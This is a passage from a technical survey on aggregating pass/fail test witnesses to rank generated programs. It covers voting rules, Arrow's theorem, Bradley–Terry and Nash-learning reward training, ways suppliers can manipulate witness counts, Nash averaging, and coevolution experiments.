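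The lottery is also more stable when the candidates include copies of the same program. Suppose the only candidates are P4, P5 and P6, and a language model has written P5 twice. P4 beats both copies, both copies beat P6, and P6 beats P4. Copeland's rule now gives P4 2 points, each copy 1.5 and P6 1, although the three programs tied before P5 was duplicated. Kemeny's rule also puts P4 first and P6 last. In the maximal lottery, the copies share P5's one-third probability, and P4 and P6 keep one third each. This holds only for exact copies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that even almost identical programs can change the lottery.

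*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) explains why it is hard for a rule without randomness to offer the same protection. Population-consistency requires that if two groups of voters each produce the same choice, the combined group also produces it. Cloning-consistency requires that copies of one candidate do not affect the others. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) restates a proof that no rule without randomness satisfies both. According to the 2015 paper, maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies population-consistency and a stronger form of cloning-consistency.

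### When the choice of rule stops mattering

When candidates are judged pass/fail on the same pool of inputs, a candidate with more passes beats every candidate with fewer, so Copeland's rule gives the same ranking as the pass count. Kemeny's rule, with the majority in each pair as the recorded win, can follow that ranking without contradicting any recorded win. If m(A, B) is the net witness count, the average margin of a mix of candidates against B is the mix's average number of passes minus B's. This margin is nonnegative against every B only if the mix contains only candidates with the most passes.

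The rules also agree about a fully correct program if the search finds a witness against each flawed one. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules then rank the correct program first, and the lottery selects it with probability 1.

If the search for witnesses is weak, Copeland's rule can rank a flawed program above a correct one. Suppose the search finds no witnesses that separate a correct program C from D, E or F, so C ties with all three, while D beats E and F. Copeland's rule then gives C 1.5 points and D 2.5. Ranking by fewest losses avoids this mistake, because true witnesses never give a correct program a loss.

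### Where Arrow's theorem applies

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that several reasonable demands on a voting rule are incompatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions. With inputs in place of voters, they are:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of rankings, one from each input.
- It always returns a ranking of the candidates, possibly with ties.
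- If A does better than B on every input, the rule ranks A above B.
- No single input is a dictator, meaning that the final ranking always follows its strict preferences.
- The ranking of A against B depends only on how the inputs rank those two.

With more than two candidates, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Pass/fail verdicts avoid this result only because they don't meet the first condition. An input with only two possible verdicts can't rank three programs first, second and third, so the rule never has to handle such rankings. Counting passes satisfies the other four conditions.

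*Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Maniquet and Mongin, 2014) proves that the pass count is the only rule that satisfies a slightly different set of conditions. It keeps the third and fifth conditions, and requires the rule to treat all inputs alike and to tie any two candidates that pass the same inputs. Together, these conditions force the rule to rank a dominating candidate above the one it dominates, even though the third condition by itself applies only if A passes every input and B fails every one. A count weighted by use doesn't treat all inputs alike, because the weights are meant to make some inputs count more than others.

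Maniquet and Mongin also show that the impossibility returns if the output has only two classes, such as "accept" and "reject". Suppose X passes only input 1, Z passes only input 2, and Y passes neither. A rule that accepts the programs with the most passes will accept X and Z and reject Y. If Z also passes input 1, the rule accepts only Z and rejects both X and Y. The label for X and Y has changed from a preference to a tie, although neither program's results have changed. Anyone who trains a model by marking the best of several programs as good and the rest as bad faces this problem.

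Grading outcomes can avoid Arrow's impossibility result if every input uses the same scale. With an odd number of inputs, ranking candidates by their median grade satisfies versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. The three programs whose running times formed a cycle each took 1, 2 and 3 seconds on the three inputs, in different orders, so they tie with a median of 2 seconds.

Another way to avoid the problem is to restrict which rankings can occur, as *Beyond Arrow* (2026) discusses for benchmarks that combine several metrics. For example, suppose programs differ only in the size of a memory buffer, and each input has a best size, with performance falling steadily on either side of it. Majority comparisons over an odd number of such inputs cannot form a cycle, by a theorem that the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948.

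Pair-specific witnesses lack the protection of pass/fail verdicts on a common pool. If the search runs an input on only two programs, it gets no verdict on the others, so the input doesn't sort all the candidates into two classes. If every pair is incomparable, a search that keeps one witness per pair can record any pattern of wins.

For such records, a simpler argument than Arrow's shows the conflict. Suppose that a rule ranks each pair using only that pair's record and ignores the candidates' names. It must then always put the winner of a recorded win above the loser, always below, or always level. When wins form a cycle, the first two options don't give a ranking. The only such rule that always returns a ranking therefore declares all candidates equal.

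Every useful rule for these records must give up some desirable property. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules let other candidates affect the order of a pair, as P1 did for P5 and P6. A maximal lottery doesn't produce a full ranking. Running every program on all the inputs the search found removes the conflict, because the programs are then compared on a common pool of inputs.

*An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2016) proves that no ranking method for incomplete or repeated comparisons can satisfy both of these conditions: comparisons between other candidates should not affect the order of A and B, and a candidate with better results against stronger opponents should rank higher. For example, if A beats C and B beats D, the result between C and D suggests which opponent was stronger, and so whether A or B should rank higher. Both conditions can be satisfied when every pair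 of candidates is compared once.

### What a Bradley–Terry model learns from a cycle

If r(A) is the score of A, a Bradley–Terry model's probability that A beats B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Training minimizes the loss ln(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), summed over every recorded win of A over B. In the cycle of P4, P5 and P6, the three score differences add up to zero, so their average is zero. Because the loss function is convex, the average loss is at least the loss at a difference of zero, which is ln(1 + e⁰) = ln 2, or about 0.69. It equals ln 2 only when all three differences are zero. The best fit to a perfect three-way cycle therefore gives equal scores, and its loss per comparison is the same as that of giving each side a 50% chance of winning.

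Halpern and colleagues show more generally that if each candidate can have any score and the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the fitted scores rank the candidates by their Borda count. They also show that if the trainer first reduces each pair to a majority winner, as many systems do, the scores follow Copeland's rule instead. This reduction discards the size of each win, so 99 witnesses against 2 produce the same label as 51 against 50.

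For the six recorded wins, P4 and P6 therefore get the same score, and P5 and P1 share a lower one. At the best fit, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If q is the probability that a higher-scoring program beats a lower-scoring one, P4's expected number of wins is 1/2 against P6 plus q against each of P5 and P1. P4 has two wins, so 1/2 + 2q = 2, which makes q 75% and the difference in scores ln 3. The predicted chance that P6 beats P5 is therefore 75%, although P5 won their only recorded comparison. The average loss is about 0.61, not far below ln 2.

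Training a language model on these scores changes how often it writes each program. In the standard method, the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β controls the strength of training. If the four programs start at 25% each and β is 1, P4 and P6 each rise to 37.5%, and P5 and P1 each fall to 12.5%. If β is 2, the figures are 45% and 5%.

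If P5 beats P1 instead of losing to it, P1 loses every comparison. Its fitted score then falls without limit, while the other three scores are equal. In that limit, P4, P5 and P6 get a third each and P1 gets nothing. At β = 1, choosing one different witness raises P5 from 12.5% to 33%.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. According to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), standard DPO also assumes one score per response, so it cannot represent a cycle either.

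### Tie labels and soft labels

A tie label gives each side half a win. The loss for such a pair is lowest when the two scores are equal, and that minimum is again ln 2. Three ties among P4, P5 and P6 therefore give the same best scores and the same loss as the cycle, but the tie labels don't depend on which witness the search kept. Another option is R. R. Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives ties their own probability.

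Labelling P5 as tied with P4 and P6 pulls its score towards theirs. If the trainer instead abstains on those pairs and labels only the two dominated pairs, the data doesn't fix P5's score, which then depends on what the model has learned about similar programs.

Soft labels keep more of the evidence by using the share of witnesses on each side. On inputs 0, 1 and 2, P5 has two witnesses against P1 and P1 has one against P5, so the label gives P5 a probability of 2/3. This is more informative than a win for either program, but it has a trap, even on a common pool. Suppose that A passes inputs 3, 4 and 5, B passes 1 and 2, and C passes only 1. The soft labels are:

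| Pair | Witnesses on each side | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 and 2 | A 60% |
| A and C | 3 and 1 | A 75% |
| B and C | 1 and 0 | B 100% |

A's shares add up to 1.35 and B's to 1.4. A Bradley–Terry model that gives every pair the same weight therefore ranks B above A, although A passes three inputs and B only two. B benefits from dominating C, even though B has just one witness against C. Counting each witness as a separate comparison puts A first in this example. A trainer who has the full table could also avoid the problem by using the number of passes as the reward.

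### Models that can represent a cycle

Some methods learn the result of each pair instead of a single score per candidate. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one of them, the General Preference Model, which represents each response as a list of numbers and combines two lists so that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the result. With two numbers per candidate, one such formula is

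s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

where (a₁, a₂) represents A and (b₁, b₂) represents B. A positive result favors A. If every candidate has the form (r, 1), the formula reduces to r(A) − r(B), which is the Bradley–Terry model. But three points spaced evenly around a circle give a cycle, in which each candidate beats the next by the same amount. Moving the points further from the center makes the predictions more confident, so the loss on a perfect cycle can approach zero.

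*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) applies a similar approach to contest results. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) compares the General Preference Model with a Bradley–Terry model on cyclic preferences, using the small language model Gemma-2B-it, and reports that the General Preference Model predicts more of the preferences correctly. Some advantage is to be expected, because any model that gives each candidate a single score, as Bradley–Terry does, must get at least one of the three results in a three-way cycle wrong. Success on this test doesn't show that a cycle is worth learning. If the record holds one witness per pair, a model that fits the cycle of P4, P5 and P6 has learned which inputs the search tried first.

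*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives a way to check for this by splitting pairwise results into a part that fits differences between scores and a cyclic part. If each of the six wins counts as a margin of 1, the best-fitting scores are 1/4 for P4 and P6 and −1/4 for P5 and P1. Their differences account for one sixth of the sum of squared margins, and the rest is cyclic. If P5 had beaten P1 instead of losing to it, the differences between the best-fitting scores would account for half. Net witness counts from a common pool have no cyclic part, so a cyclic part in net counts is a sign of missing results, different inputs for different pairs, or inconsistent verdicts.

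*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats training a language model as a game. Two versions of the model each produce a response, and a pairwise preference model gives the probability that one response beats the other. The method looks for a version that no other version beats more than half the time. Halpern and colleagues note that this solution is a maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a fixed list of responses and no penalty for changing the original model. For the six wins, this solution would produce P4, P5 and P6 a third of the time each and never P1. In practice, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one.

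*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this approach has a solution even when preferences form a cycle and no candidate beats all the others. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that if one candidate does beat all the others, as a correct program would among flawed ones, the method selects it as long as the preference model picks the right winner in each pair. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate.

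However, much of the argument for these methods concerns disagreement between people. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that a language model should return the response that most people prefer, and should choose at random according to a maximal lottery when majority preferences don't determine one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model fails to represent majority preferences if and only if they contain a cycle. It also shows that, under a standard model of how at least three people rank responses, the probability of a cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. That result assumes that each person has a full ranking, so it doesn't carry over to pass/fail verdicts on a common pool, where the probability of a cycle is zero.

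Halpern and colleagues also describe a limit on how much average satisfaction a method can lose. They assume that people's hidden rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose according to a Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how reliably they pick the response they prefer. For large η, the best response can be at least about η times as good on average as the one that Bradley–Terry training selects. For a maximal lottery, this ratio is about η/2 in the worst case, and no method that uses one comparison per person can do better. Witnesses don't meet these assumptions, because a search picks inputs that expose differences instead of sampling what users want.

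### Abstaining or forcing an order

The case for abstaining is that no order of two programs with mutual witnesses holds for every user, and if the search kept one witness per pair, nobody chose how much each input should count. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that benchmarks for optimization algorithms usually aim for a complete order despite Arrow's theorem, and considers partial orders instead. Abstaining also avoids training a model to prefer P1 to P5 because of an accident in the search.

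Choosing a winner from only a list of wins can be just as arbitrary. Suppose P4 beats P5, P5 beats P6, and P6 beats P4. A knockout contest among them always produces a winner, but it is whichever solution sits out the first match. For example, if P4 meets P5 first, P4 advances and loses to P6.

But abstaining can discard almost every pair. Under the earlier model of unrelated errors, collecting 1,000 dominance labels on 100 inputs would take about six million pairs of programs that each pass 90% of inputs. The programs in the labeled pairs also tend to differ greatly in quality, so a model learns little from them about choosing between good programs. And someone who needs to install a program has to pick one even if none dominates the rest. In that case, weighted passes on a common pool of inputs give an order whose assumptions anyone can inspect and change.

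A compromise is to label a pair whenever all users in some stated group would agree on it. P5's reliability exceeds P1's by 1 − 2w(0), so everyone who enters 0 less than half the time prefers P5. If every user in the group does so and enters each of the three inputs at least occasionally, the rule ranks P4, P5 and P6 above P1. It leaves the pairs among P4, P5 and P6 unlabelled if the group disagrees about which of the three inputs matters most.

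## Proofs about gaming a count of witnesses

Counting passes on a common pool of inputs rules out cycles in the ranking, but someone has to choose the pool. That person or system may gain from a particular result, and adding inputs can change the ranking even when the programs stay the same.

### What each supplier gains

A neutral searcher, such as a test generator whose reward doesn't depend on which solution wins, has no incentive to favor either solution. Its count of witnesses can still be uneven, because some faults are easier to find than others and a search that finds one failure often tries similar inputs next.

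People who submit competing programs have a reason to favor their own. Suppose that programs A and B are equally good, and that a random input has a 1% chance of being a witness for A and the same chance of being a witness for B. A's author tries 1,000 inputs, B's author tries 100, and each submits only the inputs that favor their own program. The expected counts are 10 for A and 1 for B. Dividing each count by the number of inputs tried would correct for this, but only if both authors picked their inputs at random and honestly reported how many they tried.

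*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that compares language models on prompts from its users. Anyone can submit any prompt any number of times, so a supporter of one model could raise its score by submitting many similar prompts that the model handles well.

A model that earns a reward for each witness has an incentive to increase the number of witnesses, regardless of which solution wins. Once it has found one failure, varying that input slightly is usually an easier way to earn more reward than searching for a different fault.

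Rewarding the supplier for each pair of candidates that an input separates creates another bias. If k of n candidates pass an input, it separates k(n − k) pairs. With ten candidates, an input that five pass separates 25 pairs, while an input that only one passes separates 9. The supplier therefore gets a larger reward for finding the first kind of input, even though the second may single out the only correct program.

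In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated suppliers of both models and prompts. Each model had a level of competence in several skills, and each prompt tested some mix of those skills. Every round added a model chosen to maximize its own Elo rating, a rating from chess closely related to Bradley–Terry scores, and whichever of 64 possible prompts separated the existing models most. Over 32 trials, both models and prompts became concentrated on fewer skills. A new model raised its rating most by improving at the skill that was already most common among the prompts, and a new prompt separated the models most by testing the skill on which they differed most.

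### Why a count has no natural unit

Suppose two programs sort lists of numbers. Program A crashes on the empty list and is otherwise correct. Program B drops repeated numbers, so it is wrong on every list that contains a repeat. Each program has one fault, but the empty list is the only witness for B against A, while there is no limit to the number of witnesses for A against B. Someone who often sorts empty lists and never has repeated numbers should prefer B, however many witnesses A's author submits.

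Testing every input up to some size doesn't settle the matter either, because the share of inputs on which B fails depends on the range the tester chose. Among lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 9, about 70% contain a repeat. If the numbers run from 0 to 999, only about 1% do, though B's fault is the same.

If each program fails on infinitely many inputs where the other succeeds, a supplier can set A's soft label to any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. Submitting m witnesses for A and n for B gives A a label of m/(m + n). For example, A gets 75% with thirty witnesses for A and ten for B, and 25% with those counts swapped, even if all forty verdicts are correct each time.

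### Ten copies of one input

P4, P5 and P6 pass {0, 1}, {1, 2} and {0, 2}, so they tie at two passes each when the pool contains each input once. Repeating some inputs breaks the tie:

| Pool | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 once each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 once, 2 ten times | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| 0 once, 1 and 2 twice each | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Ten copies of input 2 leave P4 nine points behind, even though input 2 is still the only input in the pool that P4 fails. A maximal lottery based on net witness counts handles copies of a candidate well, but it would now never choose P4. The third row shows that P5's author can do better by copying both inputs that P5 passes, because copies of input 2 also help P6.

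Copying can make a candidate C the sole winner if and only if no other candidate passes every input that C passes. Suppose that C passes m inputs in the pool and fails n, and someone submits copies until each input that C passes appears n + 1 times. C then scores (n + 1)m. Any candidate that fails at least one of those m inputs scores at most (n + 1)(m − 1) + n, which is one point less. But if some candidate D passes every input that C passes, D scores at least as high as C no matter which inputs are copied.

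Copying inputs therefore cannot raise a dominated program above the one that dominates it, and if the verdicts are correct, no program can overtake a fully correct one. All other rankings can be manipulated. For example, a program with 2 passes can beat a rival with 99 if its author submits 98 more copies of an input that it passes and the rival fails.

Repeating an input gives it more weight, so a supplier who controls the copies chooses which user the ranking serves. This makes it hard to say when copying is cheating. If input 2 appears ten times because people enter it ten times as often as the others, the scores of 2, 11 and 11 are right for those people. No one can tell from the pool alone whether the copies came from ordinary use or from P5's author.

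An evaluator can easily delete exact copies, but near-copies are harder to spot and just as effective. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a slight variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking.

### Copies of candidates and copies of inputs

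Voting research has studied a related problem since 1987, when *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) proposed a condition that generalizes protection against vote splitting, in which similar candidates take votes from each other and both lose. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, and the condition requires that adding one not change the other candidates' chances.

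When inputs act as voters, Tideman's clones are copies of a program, while the ten copies of input 2 are copies of a voter. The pass count is safe against copies of a program because each program's score depends only on its own results, but it has no protection against copies of an input. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) connects protection against exact copies in benchmarks with false-name-proofness, the requirement that nobody gain by voting under several names.

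Copies of candidates do matter for methods that learn from pairwise wins. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three have the same Elo rating. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating by 63 points and raises B's by 63, because A now has two opponents it usually loses to and B has two it usually beats.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method of learning rewards from preference pairs has this weakness even when the copies are only approximate, such as responses that differ by a synonym. The learned scores follow average win rates, so near-copies of an opponent count several times. They instead give less weight to responses that resemble others in the data, and prove that adding a near-copy then changes the learned rewards only slightly if each person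 values similar responses similarly. In a test with language models as annotators and many responses to one prompt, adding near-copies changed the standard method's output much more than the weighted method's.

This remedy protects a reward model when someone submits the same program several times with small changes. It doesn't correct a preference label based on ten variants of one input, because the repetition happened before the label entered the training data.

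### Weighting similar inputs

Berriaud and Wattenhofer deal with near-copies of tasks. They treat each task as a point in space and surround it with a ball of radius r. Every location inside at least one ball has one vote, split equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's weight is its share of all the votes. They prove that very similar tasks get similar weights, that small changes to a task change its weight only slightly, and that adding a near-copy has almost no effect on the weights of tasks at least 2r away.

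We can apply this to inputs 0, 1 and 2 by placing them on a number line. With a radius of 1/2, the balls don't overlap and each input has a weight of 1/3. Ten copies of input 2 share its weight of 1/3, so P4, P5 and P6 tie again at 2/3.

With a radius of 1, however, the balls overlap. Input 1 shares votes with a neighbor on each side and gets a weight of 25%, while inputs 0 and 2 get 37.5% each. P4 and P5 then score 62.5%. P6 scores 75% because it fails only on input 1, which the formula treats as partly redundant even though neither of the other two inputs exposes P6's fault.

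The method therefore depends on a measure of distance that reflects what the inputs test, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the user to choose. Such a measure is hard to define for programs. The inputs 0 and 1 are numerically close but often trigger different faults, while two lists with no numbers in common can trigger the same fault. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also criticize the weights that Procaccia and colleagues use, because they can change abruptly when a near copy becomes an exact one and can differ greatly between two close neighbors.

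### Capping, merging and sampling

Running every submitted witness on every candidate is a useful first step because it prevents cycles and exposes inputs on which the supplier's own program fails. But it doesn't solve the problem of copied inputs, because all three programs had already run on all ten copies of input 2.

Another defence is to keep at most one witness in each direction for each pair of candidates. Copies then have no effect on the pair's label, which depends only on whether a witness exists in each direction. But the label no longer reflects the size of a lead, so the author of a much weaker program can turn a loss into a tie by finding one witness.

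The cap is weaker if the evaluator pools the kept witnesses and counts passes. A's author may have several witnesses against B and can submit one that a third program, C, also fails. Entering more candidates also adds places to the pool.

Merging all inputs that fail for the same cause would keep some information about size, but somebody has to identify the causes. Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili define a fault as a part of a program whose replacement makes the program strictly more correct, but this doesn't give a unique number of faults. P4 returns s, and replacing that with s² repairs it on every input, so it seems to have one fault. But adding a special case that returns 4 when s is 2 also makes P4 strictly more correct. So does adding a special case for 3, then one for 4, and so on without end. The number of causes therefore depends on which repairs the evaluator accepts. Judging repairs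 requires reading the code, which comparing outputs was supposed to avoid.

An evaluator who doesn't want to look for causes could merge inputs on which the same candidates pass. This removes all copies of input 2, but it also merges unrelated faults that happen to affect the same candidates. A supplier can also game this method. Suppose that A fails on lists with a repeated number, C on lists with a negative number and D on lists of more than 100 numbers, while B handles all three. A list with a repeated number may also have a negative number, more than 100 numbers, both or neither. These four kinds of list give four different patterns of verdicts, so B can lead A by four because of a single fault in A.

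Drawing inputs at random from a fixed distribution prevents suppliers from choosing them. The share of draws that a program passes is then an unbiased estimate of its reliability for users whose inputs follow that distribution. However, random draws easily miss rare failures. If a program fails once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 draws have about a 90% chance of missing the failure, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 30,000 draws. If each such failure does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, these rare failures do as much total harm as ordinary failures on 10% of uses.

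An evaluator can also let suppliers search freely but weight each distinct witness by how often users enter that input. A thousand variants that together make up one use in 10,000 then add only 0.01 percentage points to a program's failure rate, and exact copies add nothing. This removes most of the reward for producing variants. However, the evaluator has to estimate how common each input is, which is hard for inputs such as long lists. The total also includes only the failures that someone has found, so a program with more determined opponents will still look worse.

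### Letting an opponent choose the inputs

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, sets the weights through a game. One player chooses a mix of candidates and wants them to pass, and the other chooses a mix of inputs and wants the candidates to fail. If p(A) is the probability of candidate A, q(x) is the probability of input x, and v(A, x) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the first player tries to raise

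Σ p(A) q(x) v(A, x)

and the second tries to lower it, where the sum runs over all candidates and inputs. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. The payoff there is the value of the game, and each candidate's rating is its chance of passing an input from the equilibrium mix.

With inputs 0, 1 and 2, the second player gives each a weight of 1/3, and all three programs have a rating of 2/3. If any input had a weight below 1/3, the program that fails only on that input would pass more than 2/3 of the time. Ten copies of input 2 don't help either player, because choosing a copy has the same result as choosing the original. The copies share the weight of 1/3, at 1/30 each, and the value stays at 2/3.

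If we add input 3, on which P4, P5 and P6 all fail, the second player puts all the weight on it, so the value falls to 0 and every rating is 0. P1, which P4 and P6 dominate, would also get 0. A supplier whose candidate is losing can erase the ranking by adding one input on which every candidate fails. The same input would not change the order of the pass counts.

Removing inputs that everyone fails doesn't fully solve this. A program that returns 9 for every input is right only on input 3, where the permitted outputs are 9 to 27. If it joins P4, P5 and P6 on inputs 0 to 3, the equilibrium gives input 3 a weight of 2/5 and each of the others 1/5. All four programs then have a rating of 2/5, although the new one passes one input and the others pass two. Under Nash averaging, an author can gain a great deal from one input that only their program passes.

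The same problem appears with real benchmark data. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* applies Nash averaging to eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games, after putting the scores on a common scale. The equilibrium used only four of the games and produced a four-way tie for first place. Adding a human and an agent that plays at random produced a different four-way tie, also based on four games, only one of them from the original four. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, the equilibrium put 86.5% of the weight on the only task where GPT-4 did not come first. As a result, GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

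The protection against copies can also fail when a game has several equilibria, because Nash averaging then chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Suppose that P7, which is right on every input, joins P4, P5 and P6. The first player always chooses P7, which passes on any input the second player chooses, so every mix of inputs is part of an equilibrium. The most even mix gives the same weight to every entry in the pool, including copies. If the pool contains inputs 0 to 3 once each, P4, P5 and P6 all have a rating of 1/2. If it contains ten copies of input 2 instead of one, P4 drops to 2/13 and the other two rise to 11/13.

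Balduzzi and colleagues state that copies make no difference to Nash averaging. They prove that dividing an input's weight among its copies gives another equilibrium, but not that the entropy rule will choose it. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary entropy is sensitive to copies, and replace it with a version that accounts for similarity between options. In their game, the player who chooses prompts is rewarded for separating two models, so the player gets nothing for a prompt on which every model fails.

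Marris and colleagues avoid choosing an equilibrium. Their method minimizes the largest gain a player could get by switching to any option, fixes that gain, and repeats for the remaining options. A copy has the same gain as the original, so it doesn't change the largest gain. Their ratings also stay the same if every candidate's payoff on an input shifts by the same amount, as long as the payoffs for choosing inputs don't change.

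Researchers also disagree about whether protection against copies of inputs is desirable. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that it lets evaluators include every task without worrying about redundancy, although they concede that the method takes control of the weights away from the user. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* deliberately leaves out methods with this protection, because under them repeating a task would not make it count more. Stating the weights openly would meet both concerns, since the evaluator could delete the copies and still give input 2 ten times the weight of the others.

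### False witnesses

All of these defences assume that the oracle's verdicts are correct. A single mistake in the oracle can produce any number of false witnesses. For example, the oracle described earlier that accepts only P7's outputs rejects P8's correct answers on every input from 2 upwards.

False witnesses become a larger share of the total as programs improve. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is a true witness against a program, and that the oracle is wrong on 1% of inputs, either missing a true witness or reporting one that doesn't exist. Among a million inputs, it reports 990 true witnesses and 9,990 false ones, so about 91% of the reported witnesses are false, compared with all of them when the program is fully correct.

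A second check with the same error rate would lower the false share to about 9% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Running the same checker again usually repeats the mistake, and a different checker that relies on the same reference program may repeat it too. A useful check therefore has to rerun both programs and separately confirm that the input is valid and the expected output is right.

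The defences against copying differ in how much one false witness can distort the result. In a pass count, it changes a lead by one. If the evaluator keeps one witness per direction, a false witness can turn dominance into a tie. In Nash averaging, one invalid input that makes every program crash can reduce all the ratings to 0.

An evaluator can also discourage false witnesses by charging for rejected ones. Suppose that a supplier earns r for each accepted witness and pays f for each rejected one, and that a false witness has probability a of passing the check. Submitting it loses money on average if

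f > ar/(1 − a).

If 10% of false witnesses pass, the fee has to be more than r/9. The checker may also reject true witnesses, and if it rejects 10% of them, honest suppliers lose money on average once the fee exceeds 9r. A supplier who knows the checker's mistakes can still profit, because a false witness that exploits one of them passes every time.

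## Simulations in which solutions and tests evolve together

Proofs can show that a cycle or a misleading pool of tests is possible, but not how much either hinders a search for better programs. Researchers have studied this by simulating coevolution, in which candidates and tests change in response to each other. In each generation, random mutations produce new candidates and tests. The algorithm scores candidates by the tests they pass, scores tests by the differences they reveal between candidates, and keeps those that score better. In some versions, the candidates also serve as tests for each other, as when game-playing programs compete.

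When solutions and tests evolve together, a candidate's score depends on which tests are present. Richter (2018), in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, calls this score subjective fitness and contrasts it with objective fitness, the candidate's true quality. For most games nobody can compute objective fitness, because that would mean playing every possible opponent. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) therefore prefers simple abstract models to games and robots. If a candidate is a pair of numbers, and higher numbers are better by definition, researchers can check whether objective fitness rises while the algorithm uses only test results.

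### A number game with cycles

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) defined three number games of this kind. In the intransitive one, each candidate is a point with two coordinates. The game compares two points only on the coordinate where they are closest, and the higher value wins.

| Pair | Gap on first coordinate | Gap on second coordinate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
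| (1,6) and (4,5) | 3 | 1 | (1,6), by 6 to 5 |
| (4,5) and (2,4) | 2 | 1 | (4,5), by 5 to 4 |
| (2,4) and (1,6) | 1 | 2 | (2,4), by 2 to 1 |

The three wins form a cycle. Only the second win reflects dominance, since (4,5) is higher than (2,4) on both coordinates and the other two pairs are incomparable. The cycle arises because each pair is compared on a coordinate chosen for that pair, much as a search for pair-specific witnesses uses different inputs for different pairs. The coordinates sum to 7, 9 and 6, which ranks (4,5) first.

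Watson and Pollack used the games to show how a population can return to earlier states even though each step looks like an improvement. They also found that a population can oscillate or fail even without cycles of candidates that each beat the next, just because candidates have several separate abilities or because their scores against each other differ from their true quality.

Cycles don't always prevent progress. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analyze an algorithm that keeps a single point, takes a random step of length at most 1, and accepts the new point if it beats the old one. They prove that in Watson and Pollack's intransitive game, both of the point's coordinates rise at a constant average speed.

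Half of the winning steps raise both coordinates. The other half raise one coordinate and lower the other by more, and they still win because only the smaller gap decides the game. These losses fall on both coordinates equally often and are too small to cancel the gains. If the steps are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, each winning step adds about 0.12 to each coordinate on average.

Other rules for choosing the winner give worse results. Funes and Pujals show that the point wanders at random in a perfectly balanced game, and that it doesn't help to test more mutations at once or require a new point to beat several predecessors. In a deceptive game, later points become increasingly likely to lose to earlier ones.

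Even Watson and Pollack's game causes trouble if the coordinates have a maximum, say 10. The point (10, 10) beats every other point, but (9.9, 9.9) loses to (9.2, 9.95), because the second coordinate, where the two are closest, decides the winner. Near the corner, most winning steps gain a little on one coordinate and lose more on the other, so the algorithm approaches the best point but never settles there.

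### Tests that cover only some abilities

Bucci and Pollack found that focusing can do more harm than cycles. Focusing means that the search improves some abilities and neglects others, for example because the current tests don't cover them. If every test checks only the first coordinate, (5,0) ranks above (4,9), and the search can lose the second ability entirely. No cycle appears, because every comparison depends on a single number, so a search can be free of cycles even when its tests are poor.

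De Jong and Pollack studied this with an algorithm called DELPHI, which tries to approximate the complete evaluation set described earlier. They used two problems in which candidates and tests are both lists of numbers:

- In compare-on-all, a candidate passes a test if it is at least as high as the test on every coordinate.
- In compare-on-one, only the test's highest coordinate counts.

For example, candidate (4,0) passes test (3,1) in compare-on-one but fails it in compare-on-all. Compare-on-one is harder for the search because each test checks only one ability, so the population needs tests for every ability. De Jong and Pollack measured progress by a candidate's lowest coordinate, which cannot keep rising unless the candidate improves on every coordinate.

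In DELPHI, a new candidate can replace an old one only by dominating it. A new test can replace only its parent, and only if it makes every distinction the parent makes and at least one more. A test of the first coordinate therefore can't replace a test of the second.

The easiest experiment used compare-on-all with two coordinates, and had 50 candidates and 50 tests. De Jong and Pollack compared DELPHI with five methods that rewarded tests for defeating candidates. One of the five used average scores, and the others used dominance with increasingly strict rules for survival. On average over 100 runs of 1,000 generations, all the methods made some progress, and DELPHI made the most.

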